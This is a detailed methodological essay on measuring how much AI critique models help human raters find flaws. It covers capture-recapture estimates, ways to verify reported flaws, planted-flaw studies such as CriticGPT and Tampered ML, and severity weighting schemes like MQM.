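With flaws, suppose the first rater finds *n*₁ and the second finds *n*₂, of which *m* are the same. The second rater has found a share *m* / *n*₁ of the first rater's flaws. If the two worked independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, this should also be roughly the second rater's share of all *N* flaws, so that *n*₂ / *N* = *m* / *n*₁, and therefore

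*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one rater finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The raters have found 14 distinct flaws between them, so about 6 remain.

The estimate depends heavily on the matching rule, because *m* is the number of matches. With the same two lists, a strict matcher who accepts two matches would estimate 40 flaws, while a lenient one who accepts five would estimate 16. False flaws usually make the estimate too high, because two people working alone will rarely invent the same one, so the lists get longer without gaining matches. Differences in difficulty make the estimate too low, because both raters tend to find the obvious flaws, which raises *m*.

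Shared suggestions break the assumption that the raters work independently. Suppose that the summary really does have 20 flaws, and that a critic shows both raters the same 10 of them. Both adopt all 10. They search for the other 10 as well as they did without help, so the first rater finds 5 of these and the second finds 4, with 2 in common. Now *n*₁ is 15, *n*₂ is 14 and *m* is 12, which gives

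*N* = 15 × 14 / 12 = 17.5.

The raters have found 17 distinct flaws, so the formula implies that less than one remains, when there are three. Assistance did help in this example by cutting the number of missed flaws from six to three, but the estimate makes the review look almost complete. In the extreme case, where both raters adopt the list and look no further, every flaw is a match and the formula implies that none remain.

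One possible fix is to apply the formula only to flaws that were not on the list. In the example this gives 5 × 4 / 2 = 10, and adding the 10 listed flaws gives the correct total of 20. This works only if the list doesn't influence the rest of the search. Critiques that draw both raters to the same paragraph may lead them to notice the same additional flaws there, which would again make the estimate too low. The counts are also smaller, which makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. If the two raters had shared one unlisted flaw instead of two, the estimate for unlisted flaws would have doubled from 10 to 20.

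## How does a study establish that a reported flaw is real?

After researchers merge duplicate reports, someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real before counting it as valid. The usual checks, from weakest to strongest, are the rater's own acceptance, a second rater, the answer's author, experts who don't know which group a report came from, and outside evidence such as a source text or a test run. This order is rough, since an answer's author may be a worse judge than a careful stranger. The 50% figure for model-written summaries is based only on the raters' own acceptance.

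### The rater's own acceptance

In principle, a rater who adopts a critique has compared it with the answer and found it true. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably professional translators do this. The translators received machine translations in which another person or a program had already marked errors. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add their own. In one document for each language pair, the researchers had also added false error marks. For each, they randomly picked one or two words that none of three earlier reviewers had marked and labelled them a major error of a random type.

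On average, the translators left 12.8% of these false errors unchanged in translations from Chinese to English and 24.8% in translations from English to German. A few translators raised these averages, including one who left 78.8% unchanged. The medians were 8.8% and 13.5%.

A critic's false flaws may be harder to reject than random marks because they are plausible sentences about the text. But translators kept a false error if they did nothing, while raters in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had to click a button to accept a critique. The pre-filled reviews in McAleese and colleagues' code study are closer to the translators' situation.

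The number of false flaws accepted also depends on who the raters are. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting an AI's suggested labels tended slightly to leave errors in place, which saved them work. People who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

Unassisted raters report false flaws too. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had crowd workers mark errors in short highlights of longer descriptions, and only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When experts looked at 20 marks of each error type, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information in the long description marked it as wrong. The unassisted count is therefore not a clean baseline for measuring how many false flaws a critic adds.

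### A second rater

A second rater can catch a slip or an odd opinion, but two raters may share a blind spot, and a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Riley and colleagues found that translators who weren't told whose marks they were reading deleted 21 to 25% of the errors another translator had marked and 10 to 11% of the errors they had marked themselves. A deletion is therefore only weak evidence that the marked error wasn't real.

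Experts also disagree about whether a criticism is correct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 908 of the criticisms, a second scientist also gave a verdict, and the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. But the scientists judged most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic that is less sensitive to such lopsided verdicts, which is 0.82 for the same data.

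Looking at each verdict separately helps reconcile the two statistics. If both scientists used the label "incorrect" equally often, the published figures imply that when one called a criticism correct, the other agreed about 92% of the time, but only about 36% of the time when one called it incorrect. A second expert will therefore often accept a criticism that the first rejected, so an estimate of the number of false flaws can depend heavily on who does the checking.

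The length of a critique can also sway a second rater. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, padded real peer reviews with filler, such as repeated summaries, until they were almost three times as long. People who read a padded version rated it about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than people who read the original. They also thought its points were better supported, although the researchers had added no support. If an AI critic writes longer comments than people do, second raters may confirm more of them because of their length.

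### The author of the answer

The person who wrote an answer knows the material and what each sentence was supposed to mean, but may not want to admit a mistake. Goldberg and colleagues found that researchers rated reviews recommending rejection of their own paper 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, even after accounting for the reviews' length and quality.

Saunders and colleagues used the contractors who had written misleading summaries on purpose, since these authors had less to defend. They wanted this check because a count of reported flaws can rise for two reasons. When a summary and a critique contradict each other and the rater can't tell which is right, the summary may be poor and the critique good, or the summary may be good and the critique misleading. A rater who trusts the critic reports a flaw in both cases. The contractors could tell the two cases apart because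 they knew what they had done to the summary.

The contractors looked for the intended flaws, which assisted raters found 45% of the time and unassisted raters 27%. The contractors also judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. The last two rows of the table are calculations from the published averages. The total number of critiques is the number of valid critiques divided by the share that were valid, and the number of invalid critiques is the total minus the valid ones.

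| Per misleading summary | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% | –2 points |
| Valid critiques | 0.62 | 0.96 | +55% |
| Valid critiques beyond the intended flaw | 0.18 | 0.24 | +33% |
| All critiques (calculated) | 0.85 | 1.35 | +59% |
| Invalid critiques (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 | +71% |

The rise in valid critiques is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that false flaws did not produce most of the gain, at least for these summaries. But the number of invalid critiques rose too. Of the 0.50 additional critiques per summary, about 0.34 were valid and 0.16 invalid.

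The rise in valid critiques beyond the intended flaw is much less certain, because at 0.06 per summary it is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. Most of the additional valid critiques seem to have been about the intended flaws. Excluding critiques that went beyond these flaws leaves 0.72 valid critiques per summary with help and 0.44 without, each about 60% higher than the corresponding detection rate (45% and 27%). Some summaries had more than one intended flaw, and some raters may have reported the same one twice. Since the excess is similar in both groups, repetition alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

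The contractors' verdicts have weaknesses too. A contractor who planned one flaw and wrote the rest of the summary with care may dismiss a fair complaint about those other parts. The description of the check also doesn't mention hiding which critiques came from assisted raters. Hiding this might not have worked, since a contractor could have recognised the critic's style.

A larger gap is that the check covered only misleading summaries, each of which had at least one real flaw for the critic to point out. Saunders and colleagues did not run the check on the model-written summaries behind the 50% figure, and unassisted raters had reported no flaws in almost half of those. If many of those summaries were good, the share of invalid critiques could have been well above 29%. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to count the critiques that raters accepted on summaries known to be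 good.

Saunders and colleagues also report that people agreed about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques, no more often than when comparing two answers. This is some evidence against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than answers. However, people were comparing how helpful the critiques were, and they may agree more often on whether a single critique is true.

### Experts who don't know the group

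A judge who knows that a report came from an assisted rater may treat it more harshly, or more kindly, than the same report from an unassisted one. Hiding the rater's group removes this bias if nothing else reveals the group. Kim and colleagues used a scoring sheet that labelled the AI reviewers as AI. The scientists called 82 to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Attitudes to AI may have affected these figures, but removing the labels would not have been enough to prevent this, because the AI reviews followed a fixed format of claims and quotations that no human review had.

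Experts are most useful when a false flaw sounds reasonable. In one case, an AI reviewer wrote that a paper on future air pollution in China had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, so a non-specialist might well have accepted the criticism. The expert replied that lines 489 to 496 describe the correction. Of 260 comments by the scientists on weaknesses of the AI reviewers, 37 were about this kind of mistake, where the reviewer said something was missing that was in the paper.

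Experts overlook flaws too. For *STORYSUMM* (2024), three researchers agreed on whether each story summary in a set was faithful. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the regular annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. The researchers would probably have done better if they had only needed to check specific reports. Still, a study shouldn't treat a reported flaw as false just because experts who read the summary without seeing the report didn't find it.

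### Source texts and test runs

A study can usually establish whether a statement in a summary is false by checking it against the source text. This check is less decisive for omissions, because it can show that a summary left out a fact, such as the Isle of Man Treasury's role as finance department, but not that the summary should have included it.

Even with the source at hand, some cases have no clear answer. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) had people check errors that a model had suggested in summaries, and dropped 181 examples because the people couldn't decide whether the suggested errors were real. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) documents both ambiguous examples and plainly wrong labels in datasets for checking statements against sources. Dropping unclear examples makes a dataset more reliable, but it also removes cases where a persuasive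 critique could have the most influence.

A test run is often harder to dispute. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a paper about software that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. Their tool ran the software for a "university campus" and for an "industrial district", and both times the software passed the same description to the program that draws the scene. This is strong evidence against the claim that users control the result with text.

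However, few claims can be tested this way. Of 28 papers with public code, the tool completed at least one experiment for 14 and obtained usable evidence for only 8. Even a completed run can be inconclusive. For the 3D city paper, two runs gave about 390 on an image-quality measure where lower is better, compared with the 369 reported in the paper. The tool's verdict was only "questioned", because the authors might have had an explanation.

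### The FactReview study

FactReview, the tool in these examples, lists the checkable claims in a research paper and looks for evidence in the literature, the paper's derivations and its code. It labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. Yue and colleagues tested whether its reports help people review papers. They recruited 10 master's and PhD students with reviewing experience and used 36 papers. Three participants reviewed each paper: one alone, one with a FactReview report and one with a report by Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which had received the same instructions for checking claims.

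| Help | Issues found per paper | Gain over no help | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | – | 95.6 |
| Codex | 7.1 | 27% | 33.7 |
| FactReview | 9.4 | 68% | 24.8 |

The times include reading the report and checking its evidence, but not the time researchers spent producing the report beforehand. Participants with a FactReview report finished in about a quarter of the time, so they probably did much less reading of their own.

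This count is more trustworthy in several ways than the one behind the 50% figure. Participants had to support every finding with either a location in the paper or outside evidence. Adjudicators then matched the findings to a reference list without knowing which kind of help the participant had, and counted repeated descriptions of an issue once. An issue is a claim that annotators had labelled flawed or questioned, so the list includes doubts that the paper's authors might be able to resolve.

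Yue and colleagues' main omission is not reporting how many findings in each group matched nothing on the list. Such a finding may be a false flaw or a real one missing from the list. Either way, it doesn't affect the result, so a participant who copied five false flaws from a report would have scored the same as one who rejected all five. The invalid count therefore can't be worked out here, although it can be for the summaries.

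The closest substitute is a separate test in which participants judged findings from the two tools that were absent from the unassisted reviews, without knowing which tool had produced them. They accepted 84.6% of FactReview's findings and 72.9% of Codex's, and rejected the rest or couldn't settle them. This suggests that the tools' reports contained a fair number of false flaws. It doesn't show how many of those flaws ended up in the assisted reviews, since participants could have removed some.

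Participants certainly left out a lot. The published totals imply that the 60 papers with a complete list of issues averaged between 23 and 51 each. (The range is wide because the paper doesn't report a separate total for them.) FactReview identified 77% of these issues, or between 18 and 39 per paper. If the 36 papers in the study were typical of this larger set, participants reported only about a quarter to a half as many issues as the tool had correctly identified. Perhaps they considered the others too minor, or didn't have the patience to check them all.

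### A reference list that starts with the tool

FactReview's own software drafted the reference list of claims. Annotators then compared the claims with the paper, removed invalid ones, merged duplicates and added missing ones. The annotators also decided which claims were flawed or questioned, so the software did not grade its own verdicts, but it influenced which claims the annotators considered.

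This could favour participants who saw a FactReview report in two ways. First, if the software overlooked a claim and no annotator noticed the gap, problems with that claim are missing from the list, and an unassisted participant who finds one gets no credit for it. Second, the list follows how the software divides a paper into claims, and the report presents problems in much the same units. An unassisted participant may write one broad complaint that touches on three listed issues and perhaps get credit for only one.

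When the translators in the study by Riley and colleagues started from a program's marks, they added nearly two errors of their own for each one the program had marked, so they did not simply approve its draft. Yue and colleagues also report two results that are evidence against a strong bias towards FactReview. First, Codex was slightly better than FactReview at extracting the listed claims, with a combined score for precision and recall of 85.1% against 84.3%. FactReview should have been better than other tools at this if its draft had tilted the list heavily towards its own claims. Second, FactReview found a larger share of issues than Codex by 5.8 points on the list it had helped to draft, and by 6.3 points on a list of concerns taken from public reviews that people had written independently of FactReview.

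These results compare the two tools with each other, so they don't rule out that the list favours both tools over unassisted people, since models may divide papers into claims in similar ways. The separate test, in which FactReview's findings covered 77.2% of the confirmed issues in unassisted reviews, allows a rough worst-case estimate. If the reference list contained none of the other 22.8%, unassisted participants would actually have found about 5.6 / 0.772 = 7.3 issues per paper, and the gain from FactReview would shrink from 68% to about 30%. This estimate is pessimistic because the annotators surely added some of the missing issues, and because assisted participants may also have found issues that were not on the list. However, it leaves out any effect of broad complaints earning too little credit. The list could account for a good part of the measured gain, though probably not all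 of it.

A list of known flaws made by people alone can make assisted raters look worse than they are, because it may omit real flaws that those raters find. A list drafted by the tool can have the opposite bias. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* started with errors that people had marked in an existing dataset of summaries. After annotators reviewed a model's suggestions, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Almost a quarter of those 2,131 errors were missing from the original list, so they would have looked like false flaws if an assisted rater had reported them.

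One way around this is to pool what everyone finds and judge it without knowing who found it. Yue and colleagues did this for claims, but not for issues. They combined the claims that participants and FactReview had extracted, removed duplicates, and had adjudicators discard invalid ones without knowing their source. Participants had extracted 68.3% of the remaining claims on average, and FactReview 88.1%. If they had pooled the issues from all three groups' reviews in the same way, a real issue that only an unassisted participant noticed would have counted as much as one from a tool's report.

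## What do planted flaws add, and where do they mislead?

Researchers can plant flaws in answers themselves instead of checking reported flaws afterwards. They then know how many there are to find and can compare each report with a description of the planted flaw. However, the result only covers flaws that someone thought to plant. These may be easier or harder to find than the flaws answers usually have, and some turn out not to be flaws.

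### What raters missed in the misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. A contractor could contradict a detail that was hard to find in the passage, or leave out something important that was easy to overlook. The researchers also asked for the flaws to be severe.

Raters found 27% of the intended flaws without help and 45% with it. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and probably not due to chance. The paper's list of main results gives the gain as 50%, but a rise from 27% to 45% is a 67% increase.

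By the same figures, raters missed 73% of the intended flaws without assistance and 55% with it, so assistance prevented only about a quarter of the misses. A count of valid flaws couldn't have shown this, because it can rise by half however many flaws remain unfound.

The published averages don't show why raters still missed some flaws. The critic may not have mentioned the intended flaw, or it may have mentioned it and the rater ignored or rejected the critique. A better critic would help with the first problem, but not necessarily with the second. Other researchers could work out how common each problem was, because the released data include both descriptions of the intended flaws and the lists that raters saw.

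### How contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used planted flaws on a larger scale. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code, mostly on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. They chose not to rely on unaltered programs because many have no severe flaw, and because contractors may struggle to verify an obscure criticism or to notice a problem that every critique has missed. With a planted bug, contractors know what a good critique should mention.

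A contractor added a subtle bug to a Python program that ChatGPT had written. In the paper's example, the program should create a list of *n* separate lists. The contractor changes one expression so that the program creates a single list and refers to it *n* times. The program still runs, but a change to one list appears in all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.

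To avoid obvious bugs, contractors ran a critic on the altered program three times. If it caught the bug every time, they were supposed to try a trickier one. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers. The researchers also trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits did not leave obvious traces.

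For testing, McAleese and colleagues set aside some of the programs with planted bugs and collected a second set with natural bugs. For each program in the second set, a person rating ChatGPT's answers had already given it a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They had a description of the known bug in front of them and answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

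- Does the critique point out the known bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem? (The paper calls a critique that misses none "comprehensive.")
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one false flaw?
- How good is it overall, compared with the other critiques?

The separate questions are useful because one critique can describe a serious bug correctly and also make a false claim, while another can make two trivial complaints and no mistakes. But the questions about nitpicks and false flaws only cover whether a critique contains at least one, so a critique with five false flaws can get the same score as a critique with one.

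### What CriticGPT and the contractors found

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and look things up in manuals. Other contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

This result compares models with people, so it doesn't show what happens when people use a critic. McAleese and colleagues tested that on the natural bugs, using the pre-filled reviews.

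Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews also contained more nitpicks and false flaws. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs were no more comprehensive but had fewer nitpicks and false flaws. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes make mistakes after seeing a false flaw.

Judges preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones in 60% of comparisons. CriticGPT's reviews, with no person involved, won 63% of their comparisons with unassisted ones. The difference between these two figures is small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that judges valued the contractors' corrections much. (A separate test, in which contractors had to pick the working program from a pair, went badly for the critics.)

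Having a reference bug also made judges agree more. They agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether the critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the program was an ordinary low-rated one, and agreed much more when it had a planted bug.

More agreement among judges makes results less noisy, but not necessarily more accurate. Judges who have all just read the same bug description will tend to reward critiques that mention that bug. If a critique points out a different serious bug, each judge has to verify it alone, and may not bother.

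### More comments, more bugs, more false flaws

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false or trivial complaints. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported nonexistent bugs more often also caught more real ones.

They used length to control how critical CriticGPT was. Their software makes the model quote a piece of the code, which it then has to comment on. It generates four versions, keeps the two that score best with a reward model trained on contractors' ratings, and extends each of these in four new ways. After four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The software then picks the one with the highest value of

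reward score + *λ* × number of quoted passages.

A higher *λ* favours longer critiques. The four settings the researchers tried averaged two, three, four and five comments per program. The share of bugs caught therefore depends partly on the *λ* they choose, just as the gain in the summary experiment depended on how many critiques they displayed.

Adjusting *λ* to catch more bugs also produces more false flaws, but a person or a better model can improve the trade-off. For a given level of false or trivial complaints, assisted contractors were more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone at any setting. In a later account of its code reviewers, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex, which could search the whole project, had higher recall and precision than GPT-5. OpenAI also says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

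### Planted flaws can be harder or easier than natural ones

The planted bugs in the CriticGPT study were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to spot, which affected the comparison between model and human critiques. Judges preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural ones.

The lower figure isn't necessarily the better estimate. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs, so that set leaves out the bugs that raters overlooked, and people should do relatively well on it. The planted bugs probably favoured CriticGPT, which had trained on thousands of similar ones, although they also had to be bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which worked against it. It is hard to say which set is closer to the full range of ChatGPT's mistakes.

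Other planted bugs are too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review code that describes the behaviour of computer chips. For 42 designs, the benchmark has both a real bug, made by a model that tried and failed to write the code, and a planted one, made by software that changed one small thing, such as an operator. Across all models, reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own mistake is surrounded by code that looks right.

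The difficulty of the planted flaws also affects how useful assistance appears. If unassisted raters already find 90% of them, a critic can add at most 10 percentage points. If the flaws are so subtle that the critic misses them too, it can't add much. A critic looks most useful on flaws that people miss and it catches, and researchers who choose flaws by trial and error could unintentionally end up with many of these.

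Detection also depends on the type of flaw. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

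Raters can check the source for anything a summary omits, but they still have to decide whether the omission matters. Researchers who plant only false statements avoid this judgment, but they would learn little about whether a critic helps with omissions, which were the subject of most critiques in the summary experiment.

Training on planted flaws can teach a critic to leave out the types of error that were rarely planted. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many such types. When they tested it on natural bugs without the search for longer critiques, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which a score on planted bugs alone would not have shown. They attribute this to CriticGPT's greater caution and its smaller amount of training compute.

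Planted flaws also tend to be in one place, which makes them easier to describe and match. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines, a case they did not study.

Finally, an answer with a planted flaw usually has other flaws that nobody planted. Suppose a summary has a planted wrong date and also leaves out the most important person in the story. A rater who reports only the missing person gets no credit, even if that is the worse flaw. The CriticGPT study's question about comprehensiveness was meant to cover such cases, but it works only if the judges notice what a critique has missed.

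### Is the planted flaw really a flaw?

A planted flaw may be trivial, or may leave the altered answer just as good as the original. This is more likely now that models do much of the planting. When *FLAWS* (2025) asked models to put errors into scientific papers, the models sometimes made only superficial or stylistic changes. It then told them to undermine one of each paper's main claims, keep the text coherent, and make sure a reader could detect the error from the paper alone.

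*FindTheFlaws* has five datasets that contain both planted and natural errors, and it shows several ways to check the planted ones. For questions in mathematics and related fields, GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution, and the researchers checked both the error and GPT-4's explanation of it. They kept 95 of the 187 expert solutions. Some of the others had mistakes in the original solution or too little detail to verify, and for some GPT-4 had not produced a reasonable error.

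GPT-4 drafted 198 flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts, most of whom had PhDs, tried to make them more convincing. The experts changed 165 of the drafts. They were asked for errors that could fool a non-expert with internet access, and for a first error that other experts would agree on. The researchers changed the answer choices for 19 questions, most often because an expert couldn't argue convincingly for any of the wrong answers.

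For programs, the researchers kept a planted bug only if the program then failed its tests. The failure shows that the bug is real, but not how much it matters.

Even with such checks, it isn't always clear whether someone has found the planted flaw. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model the correct and the flawed solution, told it which was which, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the experts' 78.5% of the time on the science questions and 90.5% on the mathematical ones. Some mismatches may be o3's mistakes, but others probably reflect ambiguity about where an argument first goes wrong. A rater who scores 70% on such questions may therefore have found more than 70% of the flaws.

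### The hardest planted flaws are the most doubtful

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used planted flaws to test whether models can judge plans for machine learning experiments. They took experiments from well-regarded papers and had a model rewrite each plan with one serious flaw. For example, the flaw might be choosing a program's settings using the data that will later test it, which makes the results look better than they are. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs of plans. A typical plan is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes only 2% of the text.

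Each pair had to pass automatic checks. Models checked that the original plan was faithful to the paper, that the edit would change the experiment, that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper, and that the wording did not reveal which version had been altered.

People with graduate training in machine learning then reviewed 210 pairs. They first chose the better plan without knowing which one had been altered. After learning the intended flaw, they judged whether it was real and serious enough to make the plan clearly worse. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample overrepresented difficult pairs, and after correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

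The share was much lower for pairs that strong models got wrong:

| Top models that chose correctly | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| 1 of 3 | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| 2 of 3 | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| All 3 | 963 | 41 | 93% |

If these shares hold for the whole benchmark, about 250 pairs are invalid or ambiguous, and about 100 of them are among the 290 that all three models got wrong. Those 290 pairs make up 16% of the benchmark but include about 40% of its invalid or ambiguous pairs. Some of the answers scored as missed flaws therefore contradict labels that are themselves questionable. Reviewers who rejected a flaw usually agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but considered the new version a reasonable alternative.

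Mahmud found a more extreme case. In 6 of 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy code did the same thing as the correct code and failed its test only because of how the simulator worked. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that models missed. Researchers who select flaws for difficulty, as OpenAI did with its rule about missed attempts, should therefore expect to collect more flaws that aren't real, unless they check the hardest ones with particular care.

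Doubtful labels also limit how high a score can be. Tampered ML gives credit only if a model picks the original plan both when it comes first and when it comes second, so random guessing scores 25%. A judge who was right about every valid pair and guessed on the rest would score about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, which is about 22 points below a perfect score but only about 12 below this limit.

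The 86% may be too high, because reviewers learned what the flaw was before they judged it. In 46 of the 73 pairs where the reviewer had preferred the altered plan, the reviewer then called the flaw valid. Perhaps these reviewers had missed a real flaw and recognised it once it was pointed out, which is how critiques are supposed to work. Or the description may have persuaded some of them that a reasonable choice was a flaw. Since each pair had only one reviewer, the results don't show how often this happened.

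Comparing two versions is also easier than reviewing one. When models rated each plan separately, every model's accuracy fell, by 4 to 19 points. Models also did better on difficult pairs when told that one plan contained a deliberate flaw. Human raters who know or suspect that a study contains planted flaws might similarly look harder than they would in ordinary work. The study would then overstate how many flaws unassisted raters normally find, and could understate how much a critic helps.

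### Why some answers need to have no flaws

If every answer in a test has a planted flaw, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. In Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1 would have looked like a better reviewer than Claude Haiku 5.5 if the test had included only buggy designs, because it missed 1.8% of them and Haiku missed 3.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected 1.8%.

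Reviewers who reject a lot of designs will also reject flawed ones for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy, but identified the actual bug in only 41%. Across all twelve models, 94% of the correct rejections gave the real reason, so this was mainly a problem for the weaker models.

The proportion of flawed answers also affects precision, the share of rejections that are right. In Mahmud's benchmark, half of the designs are buggy. GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of the buggy designs and rejected 28.9% of the correct ones, so 77% of its rejections were right. If only one design in ten were buggy and the model's error rates stayed the same, only 27% of its rejections would be right. Planted flaws usually make flawed answers more common than they are in practice, so a test that uses them can greatly overstate precision.

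Researchers can easily find good comparison answers for short programs because they can test the programs. In *FindTheFlaws*, about half of the programs are correct solutions written by people. A summary with no flaws is harder to produce, since every summary omits something. Researchers could ask experts for summaries that the experts would accept without changes, then count the complaints that assisted and unassisted raters make about them.

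*To Err Is Human* (2025) avoids the need for a paper without mistakes by measuring recall and precision on different material. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers and counted how many an AI checker found. To measure precision, they ran the checker on published papers and reviewed all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of them.

However, combining the two figures can give the wrong total. Suppose a checker reports 10 mistakes in a paper and 80% of them are real. If it finds 60% of planted mistakes, the paper would seem to have about 8 / 0.6 = 13 real mistakes. But if natural mistakes are harder to spot and the checker finds only 40% of them, there are 20.

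Researchers can also plant errors in the help that raters receive. For *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos alone, then rated them again with an AI's scores and explanations. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original, and used 80 correct scores for comparison. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Researchers could also add false critiques to a critic's list and count how many of them raters accept. Raters' responses to the correct critiques on the same list would show whether they were simply rejecting everything.

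## How should minor and serious flaws be weighed?

A plain count gives a misspelled word as much weight as naming the wrong parent in a summary. To avoid this, many studies grade each flaw's severity. They can then report a separate count for each level, give worse flaws more weight in the total, or judge each answer by its worst flaw alone. The choice of method can change whether assistance appears to have helped.

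### Severity in the summary experiment

Saunders and colleagues reported separate counts by severity. Their raters graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. With assistance, raters reported more flaws at every level, but the largest increase was in minor flaws.

The flaws that assisted raters report are less serious on average only if minor flaws make up a larger share of the total than they do for unassisted raters. Most of the additional flaws can be minor without that share changing. Suppose unassisted raters report 60 minor flaws and 10 serious ones. If assistance raises both numbers by 50%, it adds 30 minor flaws and 5 serious ones, and minor flaws are still six-sevenths of the total.

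Counting minor and serious flaws separately lets readers choose their own weights, but serious flaws are rare, so their counts are small and uncertain. In the earlier test by Saunders and colleagues, unassisted raters reported only 0.74 flaws of any kind per summary. Few of those can have been critical, so a handful more or fewer could change the comparison for critical flaws.

Another problem is that raters graded the flaws they reported, so different people graded the assisted and unassisted groups' flaws. An unassisted rater who has spent several minutes tracking down an error may consider it more serious than an assisted rater who accepted the same error from a list. Conversely, the critic's confident wording may make a small omission seem important to an assisted rater. Either effect could be mistaken for a difference in the flaws themselves. Researchers could avoid this by having the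 same judges grade both groups' flaws without knowing who reported them.

### Penalty points

Translation evaluators have the most developed system for combining severity grades into one number. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework in which evaluators mark each error in a translation with a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the formula for the total penalty as

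penalty = Σ (number of errors × severity multiplier × error type weight),

where the sum covers every combination of type and severity. The basic score is then

score = 100 − 100 × penalty / number of words.

The default multipliers are 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A neutral error is a matter of preference or not the translator's fault. A minor error has a limited effect on how well the text serves its purpose, and a major error has a serious effect. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. The type weights let a client penalise mistranslations more heavily in a contract and poor style more heavily in an advertisement. A study of summaries could similarly give false statements more weight than omissions.

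The zero multiplier would be useful in studies of critics because raters could record a nitpick without adding to the total. The scale Saunders and colleagues used has no level worth zero, so a rater who adopted a trivial critique had to grade it as at least minor.

There is no agreement on how much worse a critical error is than a minor one. On the Saunders scale it is about 8 times as bad. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses a ratio of 10, and the MQM defaults imply 25. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation uses a ratio of 30 to mark its contractors' work (*Evaluation of translation assignments*, 2024). Its multipliers are 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, so a major error counts only three times as much as a minor one.

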